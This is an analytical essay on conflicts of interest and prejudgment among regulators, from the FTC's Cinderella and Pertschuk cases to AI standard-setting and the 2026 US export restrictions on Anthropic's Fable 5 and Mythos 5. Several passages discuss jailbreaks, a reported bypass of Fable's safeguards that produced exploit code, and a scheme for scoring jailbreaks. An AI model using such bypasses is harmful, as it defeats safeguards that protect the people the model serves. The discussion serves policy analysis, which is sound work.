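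Requiring the scientist to disclose the grant seems right, but excluding her because of it seems excessive. The foundation may have chosen her because she already shared its concern, so the grant is weak evidence that money formed her opinion. But Bero and Grundy's point about the reach of sponsorship applies to charities as well as to companies. If a handful of foundations pay for most research on catastrophic risk, they can spread one point of view through the field even when each scientist is sincere. Merrill's hope of renewed support would also be stronger in a field with few funders, because an official who expects to return to research knows whose goodwill she will need.

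A think tank that dismisses catastrophic risk needs the same scrutiny, and also a check on its funding. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examine indirect financial ties at the FDA. They note that the agency has paid less attention to patient and consumer representatives whose organisations take money from drug companies than to conflicts among its scientists. An AI developer could likewise have a financial interest in the views of an organisation it funds, even if an official from that organisation owns no shares.

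David Sacks, a co-founder of the investment firm Craft Ventures, held investments while serving as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* quotes a March 2025 memorandum in which the White House counsel waived any conflict in "particular matters of general applicability" concerning digital assets. The waiver let him work on rules for the crypto industry while he had a financial interest in it.

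Sacks was selling his stakes in AI companies such as xAI and Meta, according to a memorandum the White House posted in June 2025 (Axios, 2025). He and his firm had already sold about $200 million of crypto-related assets. These steps were substantial, but they did not remove the conflict. In December, Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. The conflict may be smaller than that number suggests, because many software companies now have some tie to AI, and a count doesn't show how much a policy decision would change the value of any of them.

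The legal dispute was over whether Sacks's interests were small enough to waive, and the government may consider the size of an official's other holdings when deciding this. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public that his were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee complained more narrowly that outsiders could not verify the March waiver's factual claims because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public. In September 2025 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) announced that she and seven other members of Congress were also investigating whether he had stayed in the post beyond the 130-day limit.

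A conflict of interest depends on the circumstances in which an official makes decisions, not on what he decides. Sacks's conflict would therefore have been the same whichever position he took on AI risk. If he had opposed every safety rule, he might have been protecting his investments or expressing a sincere belief. He later supported a slowdown, which one would hardly expect from an investor, but deciding against his own interest did not remove the conflict.

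The same questions may arise about Sacks's role on the president's science council. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (July 2026), a hostile profile by a campaign group, listed the defence company Anduril and the AI coding company Replit among Craft's investments. Because the council is an advisory committee, the government could let him work on the council's report on AI risks, even with a substantial interest in the outcome, if it decided that its need for his services outweighed the potential conflict.

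## Why courts hold rulemakers to a looser test than judges

An official with no money at stake may still have made up their mind before hearing the evidence and arguments, which lawyers call prejudgment. American courts are strict about prejudgment in adjudication, where an official decides the rights or liabilities of particular parties, usually on past facts. They tolerate much more of it in rulemaking, where an official makes general rules for the future. The two leading cases arose from speeches by chairmen of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its five commissioners both decide cases and make rules.

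### The chairman and the charm school

In the 1960s the FTC accused Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools of deceptive advertising. The school had claimed, among other things, that its courses qualified students to become airline stewardesses. An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside an agency, dismissed the charges as unproven. The FTC's lawyers then appealed to the commissioners.

While the Federal Trade Commission was considering the appeal, its chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, spoke to a newspaper association about the advertisements its members accepted. He mentioned offers of a college education in five weeks and of "becoming an airline's hostess by attending a charm school", and said that advertising managers could smell deception when the odour was strong enough. Six months later he took part in the decision that the school's claims were false. The D.C. Circuit recounted these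 facts in *Association of National Advertisers, Inc., et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), a later ruling on rulemaking announced in December 1979. The passage it quotes from Dixon's speech does not name the school.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many of the challenges to government agencies, overturned the order against the school in *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970) because Dixon had taken part. The court held that an official must stay out of an adjudication if someone with no stake in the case could conclude that he had "in some measure" decided its facts and law before hearing it. This test is easy to fail. The school had to show only that an outsider might reasonably think Dixon was biased, not that he was, and even partial prejudgment was enough.

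The test concerns opinions about what a particular party did. In *FTC Rulemaking*, a 1981 law journal comment, Hogan notes that commissioners could still discuss law and policy, and that the agency could announce it suspected a company of wrongdoing. But courts had overturned FTC decisions because a chairman had referred in a speech to commissions that Texaco received, or had investigated the same facts for a Senate subcommittee before joining the agency.

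The Supreme Court had been more tolerant of opinions about a general practice. In *FTC v. Cement Institute* (1948), a trade association objected that the commissioners had already told Congress and the president that its pricing system was illegal price-fixing. The Court let them decide the case because their statements did not necessarily mean their minds were "irrevocably closed". It added that disqualifying the whole commission would leave nobody to enforce the law against the association.

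*Hortonville Joint School District v. Hortonville Education Association* (1976) concerned a school board that dismissed striking teachers after contract negotiations failed. The Court held that taking a public position on a related policy issue does not disqualify an official unless there is evidence that he cannot judge the particular dispute fairly. The board members had no personal or financial stake in the dismissals, and their knowledge of the negotiations was not enough to disqualify them.

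Both cases involved adjudication, so even an official who acts much like a judge is allowed to have stated a view on a type of conduct. The appeals court faulted Dixon because his remarks matched the disputed facts of a case he was about to decide.

### Pertschuk and children's television

Michael Pertschuk became chairman of the FTC in 1977 and soon began to campaign against television advertising aimed at children. That November he told a conference of Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, that young children could not tell advertising from other information and that advertisers "seize on the child's trust and exploit it as a weakness". He spoke of the "moral myopia" of children's advertising and argued that existing law might allow the FTC to treat it as unfair. But he also said that the commissioners must be "rigorous and open-minded", and he answered "Not necessarily" when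 a television interviewer asked whether he would like to ban such advertising.

He was blunter in his letters. In one, he described the speech as groundwork for a "fundamental assault" on television advertising to young children. In another, he told the head of the Food and Drug Administration that children's advertising was "inherently unfair" and that sugary products made a good first target because the FTC would not have to prove that sugar harmed children, only that there was a substantial controversy about it, which he called "a much lower burden of proof".

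In April 1978 the FTC published a proposal with three parts:

- It would ban all television advertising to audiences with many children too young to understand its purpose.
- For older children, it would ban advertisements for the sugary foods that posed the most serious risks to their teeth.
- Companies advertising other sugary foods to older children would have to pay for nutritional or health messages.

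Four trade associations, representing advertisers and toy makers, asked Pertschuk to withdraw. He refused, partly because he had talked about a policy question and not about any of the associations. The other commissioners supported him. The associations sued, and the cereal maker Kellogg joined them.

Judge Gerhard Gesell disqualified Pertschuk in November 1978. The Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 gave companies unusual rights in FTC rulemaking. They could cross-examine witnesses on some disputed facts, and a court had to set aside any rule that lacked substantial evidence. Gesell decided that these protections made the proceeding partly an adjudication, so he applied the *Cinderella* test. According to Hogan, he thought Pertschuk's "emotional use of derogatory terms" and his conclusory statements of fact were stronger evidence of bias than that test required.

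In *Rulemaking, bias, and the Dues of Due Process at the FTC*, published before the appeal was decided, Rabkin accepted that Pertschuk had "something less than an open mind" but thought the ruling unfortunate. He pointed out that regulators have to choose which problems to pursue. They use speeches to persuade companies to change without a rule, to test public reaction and to build support in Congress. Trucking companies had already responded to Gesell's decision by suing the chairman of the Interstate Commerce Commission because he had publicly advocated deregulating their industry. The strict test therefore threatened officials who wanted less regulation as well as those who wanted more.

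### The appeals court's argument

The D.C. Circuit reversed Gesell's decision by two votes to one. Judge Edward Tamm, who had written the *Cinderella* opinion, wrote that the court had never intended that test to apply to this kind of rulemaking.

Tamm began with the purpose of rulemaking, which is to set policy for the future. Adjudication determines whether somebody's past conduct was lawful, and it may end in a penalty. The proposed rule would have applied to every advertiser and involved no accusation that any particular one had broken the law. He did not think the additional rights under the Magnuson-Moss Act changed this, because cross-examination may improve the information behind a rule without turning rulemaking into adjudication.

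Because rules govern future conduct, they depend on a different kind of fact. Tamm took this distinction from Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law. Adjudicative facts concern what particular parties did, when and why. Legislative facts are general facts or predictions that help officials decide policy. For example, a government that accused an AI developer of hiding a failed safety test would have to establish an adjudicative fact. The likelihood that AI systems above a certain level of ability would escape human control is a legislative fact.

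Documents and witnesses can usually settle whether a company hid a test, but they cannot settle a forecast in the same way. Tamm quoted an earlier decision about airline freight, in which the court said of such a question that "a month of experience will be worth a year of hearings".

He concluded from this that facts and policy are too closely connected in rulemaking for the *Cinderella* test to work. An official can hardly propose a limit on advertising to children without assuming that the advertising does them some harm. If stating that assumption counted as prejudgment, nobody could explain why a rule might be necessary. The Magnuson-Moss Act required the FTC to publish its reasons for a proposal before it heard comments, so Congress must have expected the commissioners to reach tentative conclusions.

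Tamm also argued that policymakers need to discuss policy in public. Pertschuk had spoken before the FTC published its proposal, which Tamm considered the best time for an official to try out his views on different audiences. Judges may express opinions on policy questions and still hear cases that raise those questions, and Tamm thought it would be strange to give rulemakers less freedom.

Tamm's remaining argument was about politics. The president appoints the commissioners and the Senate confirms them, so their presence at the agency reflects a political judgement. If Congress had restricted children's advertising itself, nobody could have disqualified a senator who had campaigned for the restriction. Congress had instead given part of its power to the FTC, and Tamm did not want courts to decide which political opinions were acceptable in the people using that power.

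Tamm still thought there had to be a limit, because the hearings would serve no purpose if a commissioner had made an irrevocable decision before they began. He concluded that a court should disqualify a rulemaker, but only if challengers make a "clear and convincing showing" that he has an "unalterably closed mind" on a question crucial to the rule. This standard is stricter than the usual civil one, which requires only that a claim is more likely true than not. Tamm thought the stricter standard necessary because courts presume that officials do their duty properly.

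Tamm found the evidence against Pertschuk insufficient under this test. He thought the chairman had explained a legal theory and the factual assumptions it depended on, and that none of Pertschuk's statements showed he would refuse to consider evidence that sugary products were harmless or that children understood advertising.

### Leventhal's concurrence

Judge Harold Leventhal agreed with Tamm. He wrote that an adjudicator could conceivably start a case with a blank mind, but an agency could not sensibly start making a rule without first suspecting that something is wrong. He called it "the height of absurdity" to put an industry through a rulemaking without any such concern.

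Leventhal also contrasted an agency head's job with a judge's. A judge tries to set aside his opinion of the law he applies. An agency head takes office to carry out a programme, and people expect him to believe in it. He investigates, makes policy, talks to companies and consumer groups, and testifies to Congress, all of which may give him an opinion before a proceeding begins. Leventhal thought this acceptable as long as the agency head was able and willing to reconsider.

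Leventhal did not think the new test was very far from the tests for jurors and judges. A juror who already has an impression of a case may serve if he can set that impression aside and reach a verdict on the evidence. Judges may hear cases on legal questions even if they have already announced a position on them.

He also wrote that in future, courts should normally refuse to hear such a challenge until the agency has issued its final rule. The proceeding might never produce a rule. If it did, a court could examine how the proceeding was conducted, including how the official had dealt with objections. That could be better evidence than old speeches of whether the official's earlier views had affected the outcome. But companies would have to wait through a long proceeding that a court might later find unfair.

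### MacKinnon's partial dissent

Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the majority that the companies could sue before the rulemaking ended and were entitled to a fair decision-maker, but he disagreed about how to secure one. The majority required proof that an official's mind was unalterably closed. MacKinnon thought this would be practically impossible to prove in many cases, even when the official had in fact decided in advance.

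Under the standard he preferred, a challenger would only have to show that an official, more likely than not, could not take part fairly because of "substantial bias or prejudgment" on a critical fact. He would not have disqualified officials merely for expressing opinions on policy.

MacKinnon wanted a stricter test for several reasons. He thought that Congress had deliberately combined rulemaking with parts of adjudication in the Magnuson-Moss Act, and that the majority was trying to force the result into one category. Davis, whose definitions Tamm had used, had himself written that the two kinds of fact lie on a spectrum and that some facts are impossible to classify. MacKinnon also argued that a right to present evidence is worth little unless the person who receives it will consider it fairly.

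He rejected the comparison with Congress. Voters can remove a biased representative, and any one member has little influence among 535. A bill must also pass both houses, and the president can veto it. None of these protections applies to five appointed commissioners. Congress had therefore given the public other protections, including hearings, cross-examination and review by the courts. Treating the commissioners as legislators would create a "five man Federal Trade Congress".

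MacKinnon raised a further objection in a footnote on jurors. Leventhal had said that a juror need only be able to set an opinion aside. MacKinnon replied that the juror must do so before the trial starts, because a juror who believes the defendant is guilty until evidence changes his mind will convict a defendant who offers no evidence. Similarly, an official making rules could be willing to listen and still unfairly require companies to disprove a danger that the agency was supposed to demonstrate.

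MacKinnon examined Chairman Pertschuk's statements in much more detail than the majority had. He noted that Pertschuk had told *Newsweek*, "I am committed to taking action", and had called the advertising unfair, which was the question the hearings were supposed to answer. Only the choice of remedy seemed to remain open. MacKinnon would have disqualified him even under the majority's test.

On the evidence, MacKinnon has the better argument. Pertschuk's letter to the head of the Food and Drug Administration reads as if he was choosing the easiest route to a conclusion he had already reached, and Tamm's description of it as an outline of a legal theory is generous. But the letter does not prove that Pertschuk would have ignored good evidence that he was wrong, and nobody yet knew how firmly he would hold to his conclusion. That uncertainty saved him from disqualification under Tamm's test,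 but probably would not have under MacKinnon's.

MacKinnon's dissent is less convincing when it relies on Antonin Scalia, then a law professor. Scalia had written in 1978 that it was difficult to recall such a vigorous expression of prejudgment in a pending proceeding. But he did not say that Pertschuk had to be disqualified, and he wrote that such statements had never disqualified anyone from ordinary informal rulemaking. He thought the answer should depend on what Congress had intended, and that the mixture of procedures in the 1975 law made the answer hard to predict.

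### What happened to Pertschuk and the rule

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so Pertschuk was free to take part, but he had already withdrawn in January 1980, shortly after his victory. According to Hogan, he worried that his participation would become the main issue in a campaign for legislation barring the FTC from issuing any rule on children's advertising.

Congress nevertheless passed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act in May 1980, which took away the agency's power to make rules against commercial advertising on the ground that it was unfair. This removed the legal basis for Pertschuk's main argument, although the FTC could still act against deceptive advertising. The Act also required earlier notice of proposed rules and gave Congress a veto power over final rules that the courts later found unconstitutional. In 1981 the FTC ended the proceeding without issuing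 a rule.

Forty years later, two Republican commissioners told this story as a warning in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Christine S. Wilson and Noah Joshua Phillips* (Wilson and Phillips, 2021). They described how the *Washington Post* had called the agency a "national nanny" and how businesses and many in Congress had turned against it. They were arguing against their colleagues' plans for new rules, so they had reason to stress the failure. The outcome still fits Tamm's theory, because elected politicians dealt with an official whose policy they disliked after the court had refused to do it for them. Pertschuk also lost much of his influence by speaking as he did, even though he had won the right to speak.

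Wilson and Phillips also pointed to another protection for fairness, the independence of the presiding officers at FTC rulemaking hearings. In the 1970s, critics saw these officers as puppets of the agency's leaders. Congress and the FTC responded by making them more independent, and the agency's chief administrative law judge came to choose them. A commissioner with strong opinions would then at least have to deal with a record that someone else had compiled. The two commissioners objected to new rules that returned the choice to the chair.

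### Recommendation 80-4

The Administrative Conference addressed the problem in June 1980, in the same recommendation that distinguishes financial interests from opinions. It observed that governments often choose people for policymaking posts because they have declared their beliefs, so a judicial test would be inappropriate. But the Conference also warned that "inflexible prejudgment" of relevant facts could damage the rules and the reputation of the agencies that made them.

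In the supporting study, *Disqualifications of Decisional Officials in Rulemaking* (1980), the legal scholar Peter Strauss starts from the accepted view that officials need to be almost as impartial as judges when they decide a formal case on a record. He asks what should constrain them in other proceedings, where people had begun to press hard for disqualification. He places the question within a wider debate about government ethics, which also covered conflicts of interest, private contacts with officials and the separation of investigators from decision-makers. But he treats disqualification for an earlier opinion as legally distinct from these problems.

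The Administrative Conference limited disqualification for prejudgment to adjudicative or "specific" facts that an agency must decide on the evidence in its record. A specific fact is a narrow factual question within a rulemaking that is important enough to justify a trial-like hearing. Scalia had explained the idea to Congress in 1973, when he chaired the Conference. The agency should first establish that such a fact matters to the rule. It should then consider excluding an official only if the evidence shows that he probably has a closed mind about that fact. Neither an opinion on policy nor a factual judgement formed earlier in the same proceeding is a ground for exclusion.

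This standard differs from both opinions in the Pertschuk case, as the table shows.

| Test | What a challenger must show | Strength of proof |
|---|---|---|
| *Cinderella*, for adjudication | The official seems to have prejudged the case "in some measure" | A disinterested observer may think so |
| D.C. Circuit majority, for rulemaking | An unalterably closed mind on matters critical to the rule | Clear and convincing |
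| MacKinnon, for FTC rulemaking | Substantial bias or prejudgment on a critical fact, which prevents fair participation | More likely than not |
| ACUS, for informal rulemaking | A closed mind on a specific or adjudicative fact that the agency must decide on the record | At least more likely than not |

The recommendation's cooling-off periods can apply if a new official's last employer or client is taking part in the rulemaking, or if the official took part before joining the government. The rule need not specifically affect the employer's or client's finances. The length of the period should depend on circumstances such as how much time has passed, how general the rule is and how much the former employer stands to gain or lose. Agencies should also consider whether the Senate knew about the connection when it confirmed the official.

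The recommendation says officials should avoid "intemperate expression" that suggests an irrevocable commitment to one outcome. They may still express opinions on policy and factual judgements based on experience, and the recommendation calls such discussion with Congress, the public and regulated companies desirable. By this standard, Pertschuk could have said that advertising probably harmed small children and that the FTC ought to consider a ban, but accusing a whole industry of moral myopia was less wise. This is advice about good conduct, however, and an official who ignores it does not automatically lose the right to take part.

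The recommendation left enforcement mainly to the agencies. It said that each agency should publish a procedure for challenging an official's participation, and that officials should know they may withdraw without waiting for a challenge. The Conference did not want these standards to give courts more grounds for reviewing rules. It also applied the standards only to people with real power over the decision, so that an agency would not have to examine the opinions of every employee who contributed to a rule.

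### Later cases

Courts have continued to use the test from the Pertschuk case. In *C & W Fish Co. v. Fox* (1991), a fishing company challenged a federal ban on drift gillnets in the Atlantic king mackerel fishery. William Fox, the official who approved the ban, had publicly opposed the nets before he took office. The same appeals court found that his earlier opposition did not show an unalterably closed mind. Fox's case is harder than Pertschuk's in one way, because he had taken a position on the measure itself before adopting it.

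Airlines also failed in *Air Transport Association v. National Mediation Board* (2011), where they challenged a rule that made it easier for unions to win workplace elections. They alleged that the board had prejudged the question and asked for evidence beyond the official record. The court refused because the airlines had not already produced strong evidence of bad faith. Such claims can be difficult to bring because challengers may need private documents to prove that an official's mind was closed, but they cannot get those documents without substantial proof.

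Before Lina Khan became FTC chair in June 2021, she had written a well-known article arguing that antitrust law was failing to deal with Amazon, and had worked on a congressional report that found Amazon and Facebook to have monopoly power. Within a month of her appointment, both companies petitioned for her recusal, meaning her withdrawal from matters that concerned them. Unlike the advertisers in Pertschuk's case, they objected to opinions about their own conduct, so they could cite *Cinderella*.

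Khan did not withdraw, and in August 2021 she voted to file a revised antitrust complaint against Facebook. Judge James Boasberg rejected the company's objection the following January. A federal court would decide the case, so he compared Khan's role to that of a prosecutor, who may believe a defendant broke the law. He found that her opinions did not amount to the personal hostility or financial interest that would disqualify a prosecutor.

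Facebook, by then renamed Meta, had a better argument for Khan's recusal in 2022. The FTC challenged its purchase of Within, a virtual-reality company, in the agency's own tribunal as well as in court. Khan might eventually have had to judge the tribunal case, and before joining the FTC she had called for the agency to block any further acquisition by Facebook. She again declined to withdraw, and a majority of the commissioners supported her. Commissioner Christine Wilson dissented and cited the matter among her reasons for resigning in 2023. The FTC dropped the case after failing to get a court order against the purchase, so no court ruled on whether Khan could have judged it.

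Under the *Cinderella* test, Khan should probably have withdrawn from the Within case. An outsider could easily conclude that someone who wanted to block every purchase by a company had "in some measure" already decided to block the next one. The same opinion would not have disqualified her from writing general rules on mergers. For officials who do several kinds of work, whether an opinion disqualifies them therefore depends on the task.

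### Is the rulemaking test impossible to meet?

Both MacKinnon and Hogan objected that the test protects biased officials because hardly anyone can satisfy it. Later cases mostly support them, with at least one exception. In *Nehemiah Corp. v. Jackson* (2008), a federal judge in California considered a rule restricting certain kinds of down payment assistance for home buyers. Alphonso Jackson, the housing secretary, had told a reporter that his department intended to approve the rule even if it received critical comments. The judge concluded that Jackson had shown an unalterably closed mind.

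Jackson's statement was unusual because it concerned the proceeding itself. Pertschuk had said that advertising harmed children, whereas Jackson effectively said that objections would make no difference. Few officials would admit this. Rabkin predicted that regulators could escape disqualification by adding the word "alleged" to their speeches. Courts applying the test may therefore disqualify a candid official but not a cautious one whose mind is just as closed.

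But *Cinderella* has the same weakness, perhaps to a greater degree. Dixon would have avoided disqualification if he had left one example out of his speech, whatever he privately thought about the school. Lowering the standard of proof would disqualify more officials who voice their opinions, but it would not reveal the opinions of those who keep quiet.

The usual defence of the looser test is that safeguards other than disqualification make it less dangerous to let an opinionated official take part. An agency that makes a binding rule normally has to publish a proposal, accept comments and explain its decision. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important objection or lacked evidence, without determining what anyone believed. Congress can also change the law, as it did in 1980.

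The charge is therefore largely accurate as a description, but that doesn't mean courts should use the *Cinderella* test for every rule. MacKinnon's standard would be a reasonable compromise where a rule depends on a few facts that evidence can settle. Hogan likewise suggested adapting the test to the facts and parties. Where a rule depends on broad predictions, a strict test would exclude many of the people who have thought most about them. The case for a lenient test is weaker where an official can make a decision without giving reasons or answering critics.

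### England and Canada

English law distinguishes predisposition from predetermination. Predisposition is a tendency to favour one outcome, which a local councillor may have and may tell voters about. Predetermination means the councillor has a closed mind and will not genuinely consider the arguments before deciding. A council's decision may be unlawful if one of its members predetermined it.

Parliament strengthened the protection for councillors in section 25 of the Localism Act 2011. A court may not find that a councillor had a closed mind, or appeared to have one, "just because" of earlier conduct that indicated their view. Someone who campaigned against a housing development can therefore vote on it once elected. Predetermination is still unlawful, but a challenger needs other evidence of it, such as a refusal to read the planning report or listen to the applicant.

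The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar position in *Old St Boniface Residents Association v. Winnipeg* (1990). A city councillor had supported a developer's plans in private committee meetings and later took part in the public decision on rezoning the land. The Court held that councillors must be "amenable to persuasion". To disqualify a councillor, objectors had to show that he had prejudged the matter so completely that arguing with him would have been futile, and the Court found that they had not shown this.

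Canadian courts may also apply different standards at different stages of one case. In *Newfoundland Telephone Co. v. Newfoundland* (1992), a consumer advocate on the province's utilities board publicly attacked the pay of the telephone company's executives. The Supreme Court was lenient about the statements he made while the board was still investigating. Once the board called a hearing, he had to avoid giving a reasonable observer grounds to suspect bias. He kept up his attacks in the press, so the Court declared the board's order void.

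## Whether setting AI standards is closer to rulemaking or to judging

In the Canadian telephone case, the same commissioner could speak freely while his board was investigating but not after it had called a hearing. AI standards work also needs different impartiality rules for different tasks. One institute, and sometimes one scientist, may help choose which dangers to study, write guidance for a whole industry and then test a single company's product. A single test of impartiality would be too strict for some of these tasks or too lenient for others.

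### Five tasks

A task is closer to rulemaking than to judging mainly when it concerns an industry rather than one company, and the future rather than the past. It also matters whether the result is binding and open to challenge, because a biased official can do more harm to a company that must obey and cannot appeal.

Choosing which risks to measure is close to pure policy. An institute that assigns its few staff to cyberattacks rather than loss of human control is predicting where harm will come from. The choice binds only its own staff, and outsiders have no formal way to contest it. Officials need a prior view to make this choice, because without an opinion on which dangers matter they would have no reason to test for one before another. But an institute that never measures a danger will not produce evidence that ignoring it was a mistake.

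Like a rule, voluntary guidance is general and concerns the future, but no company has to follow it. American agencies generally do not have to invite comments on guidance, though NIST chose to publish two drafts of its AI Risk Management Framework before the final version. A company that dislikes the result can rarely sue, because courts normally review only agency actions that have legal consequences.

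A pass mark is the result a model must achieve to count as safe enough. An evaluator may find that a model's safeguards block 97 of every 100 attempts to get help with a cyberattack, but somebody has to decide whether 97 is enough. That decision depends on how much damage the other three could do, and therefore on an opinion about risk.

Governments have no agreed pass mark for "jailbreaks", which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, the company has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

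- how much ability it gives an attacker beyond what existing tools offer
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

People with different views on catastrophic risk could agree on all four scores and still disagree about when a government should act. Someone who fears the worst case might think a large gain in ability is reason enough to act, even if the jailbreak was hard to find.

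A pass mark for AI models applies to every developer, but so few companies build the most advanced models that officials may know in advance who will fail. American law does not treat setting the mark as judging for that reason alone. The D.C. Circuit relied for this on *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), which concerned what railways had to pay to use one another's rolling stock. The dissenting justices objected that the order could devastate a particular line, but the majority called the order rulemaking because it applied to all the railways. That seems right for AI too if officials set the mark before they see any results, but if they set or move it once they know which model falls short, they are effectively deciding a case.

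Testing an unreleased model concerns one company. The model's behavior in the test is an adjudicative fact, although the tester may also have to forecast how attackers would use the model. In the United States, companies submit their models voluntarily but have no formal way to appeal a badly run test.

Advice on a restriction may cover a company's past conduct, such as hiding a test result, as well as the future danger of its product. The adviser does not make the decision, but the resulting order can be binding.

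| Task | Whom it concerns | Past or future | Binding in the US? | Open to formal challenge in the US? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which risks to measure | The whole field | Future | Only on the institute's staff | Hardly at all | Rulemaking |
| Writing voluntary guidance | The industry | Future | No, unless a contract or law adopts it | Comments if the agency invites them; rarely a lawsuit | Rulemaking |
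| Fixing a pass mark | The industry, though perhaps only a few firms | Future | Only if a binding rule or contract uses it | Yes, if it is part of a binding rule | Rulemaking, unless officials already know who will fail |
| Testing a named company's unreleased model | One company | Present abilities, with some forecasting | No | No formal appeal | Judging |
| Advising on a restriction | One company | Both | The advice is not; the order is | Depends on the statute | Judging |

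The stricter norm should apply once an official's work concerns an identified company. This usually happens when officials test a named model, but it can also happen when they adjust a pass mark after seeing the results.

Testers are not legally adjudicators, because they do not decide anyone's rights. The practical reason for holding them to the stricter norm for adjudicators is that if a tester has prejudged a model, nobody later in the process is well placed to notice. A minister who receives a test report usually cannot repeat the test, and the company may not be able to show outsiders what went wrong without revealing secrets.

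This norm would exclude fewer people than it might seem to. Even in adjudication, the Supreme Court has allowed officials to publicly state opinions on the general practice or policy involved. Paul Christiano's estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe would therefore not prevent him from testing a new model from OpenAI or Google. But if he had said that one company's next model was bound to be dangerous before he tested it, he probably should not test it. The institute could give that test to a colleague and let Christiano continue with the rest of his work.

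### The restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

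The letter followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that eight other models, some much weaker, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the trade publication CyberScoop, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, also described the abilities in the Amazon report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

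Two weeks later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new safeguard that the company said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

The restriction is hard to classify as either rulemaking or judging. It named one company and two products, as a judgment would, but it depended largely on a forecast of what foreign users might do. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two legal powers, one allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the other covering the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered it unprecedented to use these grounds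 against every foreign person. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Anthropic lacked the usual protections of both rulemaking and adjudication. A section of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export controls, with narrow exceptions, from the general federal law on how agencies make rules and decide cases and how courts review both, so that law did not require the Commerce Department to publish a proposal or hold a hearing. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the case once the controls ended, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The lawsuit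 therefore produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

Anthropic had some chance to argue its case. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying a Politico report, describes three calls that day in which chief executive Dario Amodei told Lutnick and other senior officials that they had misunderstood the problem. But that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had offered only verbal evidence, which is difficult to rebut without seeing the evidence itself.

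The reported signs of prejudgment concerned Anthropic, not the general risk of catastrophe. Two unnamed White House officials said the administration had begun considering sanctions weeks earlier, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*. One of them said the dispute had united rival officials against a "common enemy". If Federal Trade Commission commissioners had spoken this way about a company before deciding its case, the *Cinderella* test would very probably have disqualified them.

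The officials also gave reasons for their distrust. Anthropic had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive early access to Mythos, then disclosed that about 50 others already had it. The officials said the company took days to name them, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic replied that it had not withheld the name of a partner. The officials may therefore have been reacting to something Anthropic actually did. A hearing can settle what Anthropic disclosed and when, whatever anyone there believes about the future of AI.

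It is less clear whether the government was even-handed between companies. The R Street Institute, a think tank sceptical of regulation, accused the government of applying controls selectively to a disfavoured firm, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was vulnerable to the same technique. But Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. Both companies were therefore under pressure, though only Anthropic received an order.

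Accounts of the US testing institute's part in the decision also differ. Transformer reported that the institute was "only peripherally involved" and that the outcome came from a struggle for influence among senior officials and business leaders. In testimony to Congress reported by S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, denied that a telephone call had prompted the letter and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said that assessment was the job of another part of the department and named the institute.

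Both accounts may be true, because an institute's assessment can have little effect on the decision. Kessler had reason to make the decision sound technical, and S&P Global does not report him saying that the institute had recommended a restriction. According to Anthropic, the institute's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought this of the original safeguards before 12 June, the restriction went against the government's own technical evidence. But Anthropic benefited from this claim, and the administration had stopped the institute from publishing its assessments that month.

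A scientist's opinion on human extinction would probably have made little difference to this decision. Anthropic needed officials who had not already turned against it, and a statement of the evidence so that it could respond. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control based on technical thresholds, which would apply to every developer. Officials with strong views on AI risk could reasonably help write such a rule. People who had not prejudged a particular model would then decide the narrower question of whether it crossed a threshold.

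### The checks that voluntary standards may lack

Courts tolerate opinionated rulemakers partly because public comment, a written record and judicial review check their work. Officials who write voluntary guidance may face none of these checks. Judging them only by the closed-mind test would give them as much freedom as a rulemaker with far less supervision. This is a serious objection to applying that test to them, because the D.C. Circuit justified its tolerance for a particular kind of proceeding, not for government experts in general.

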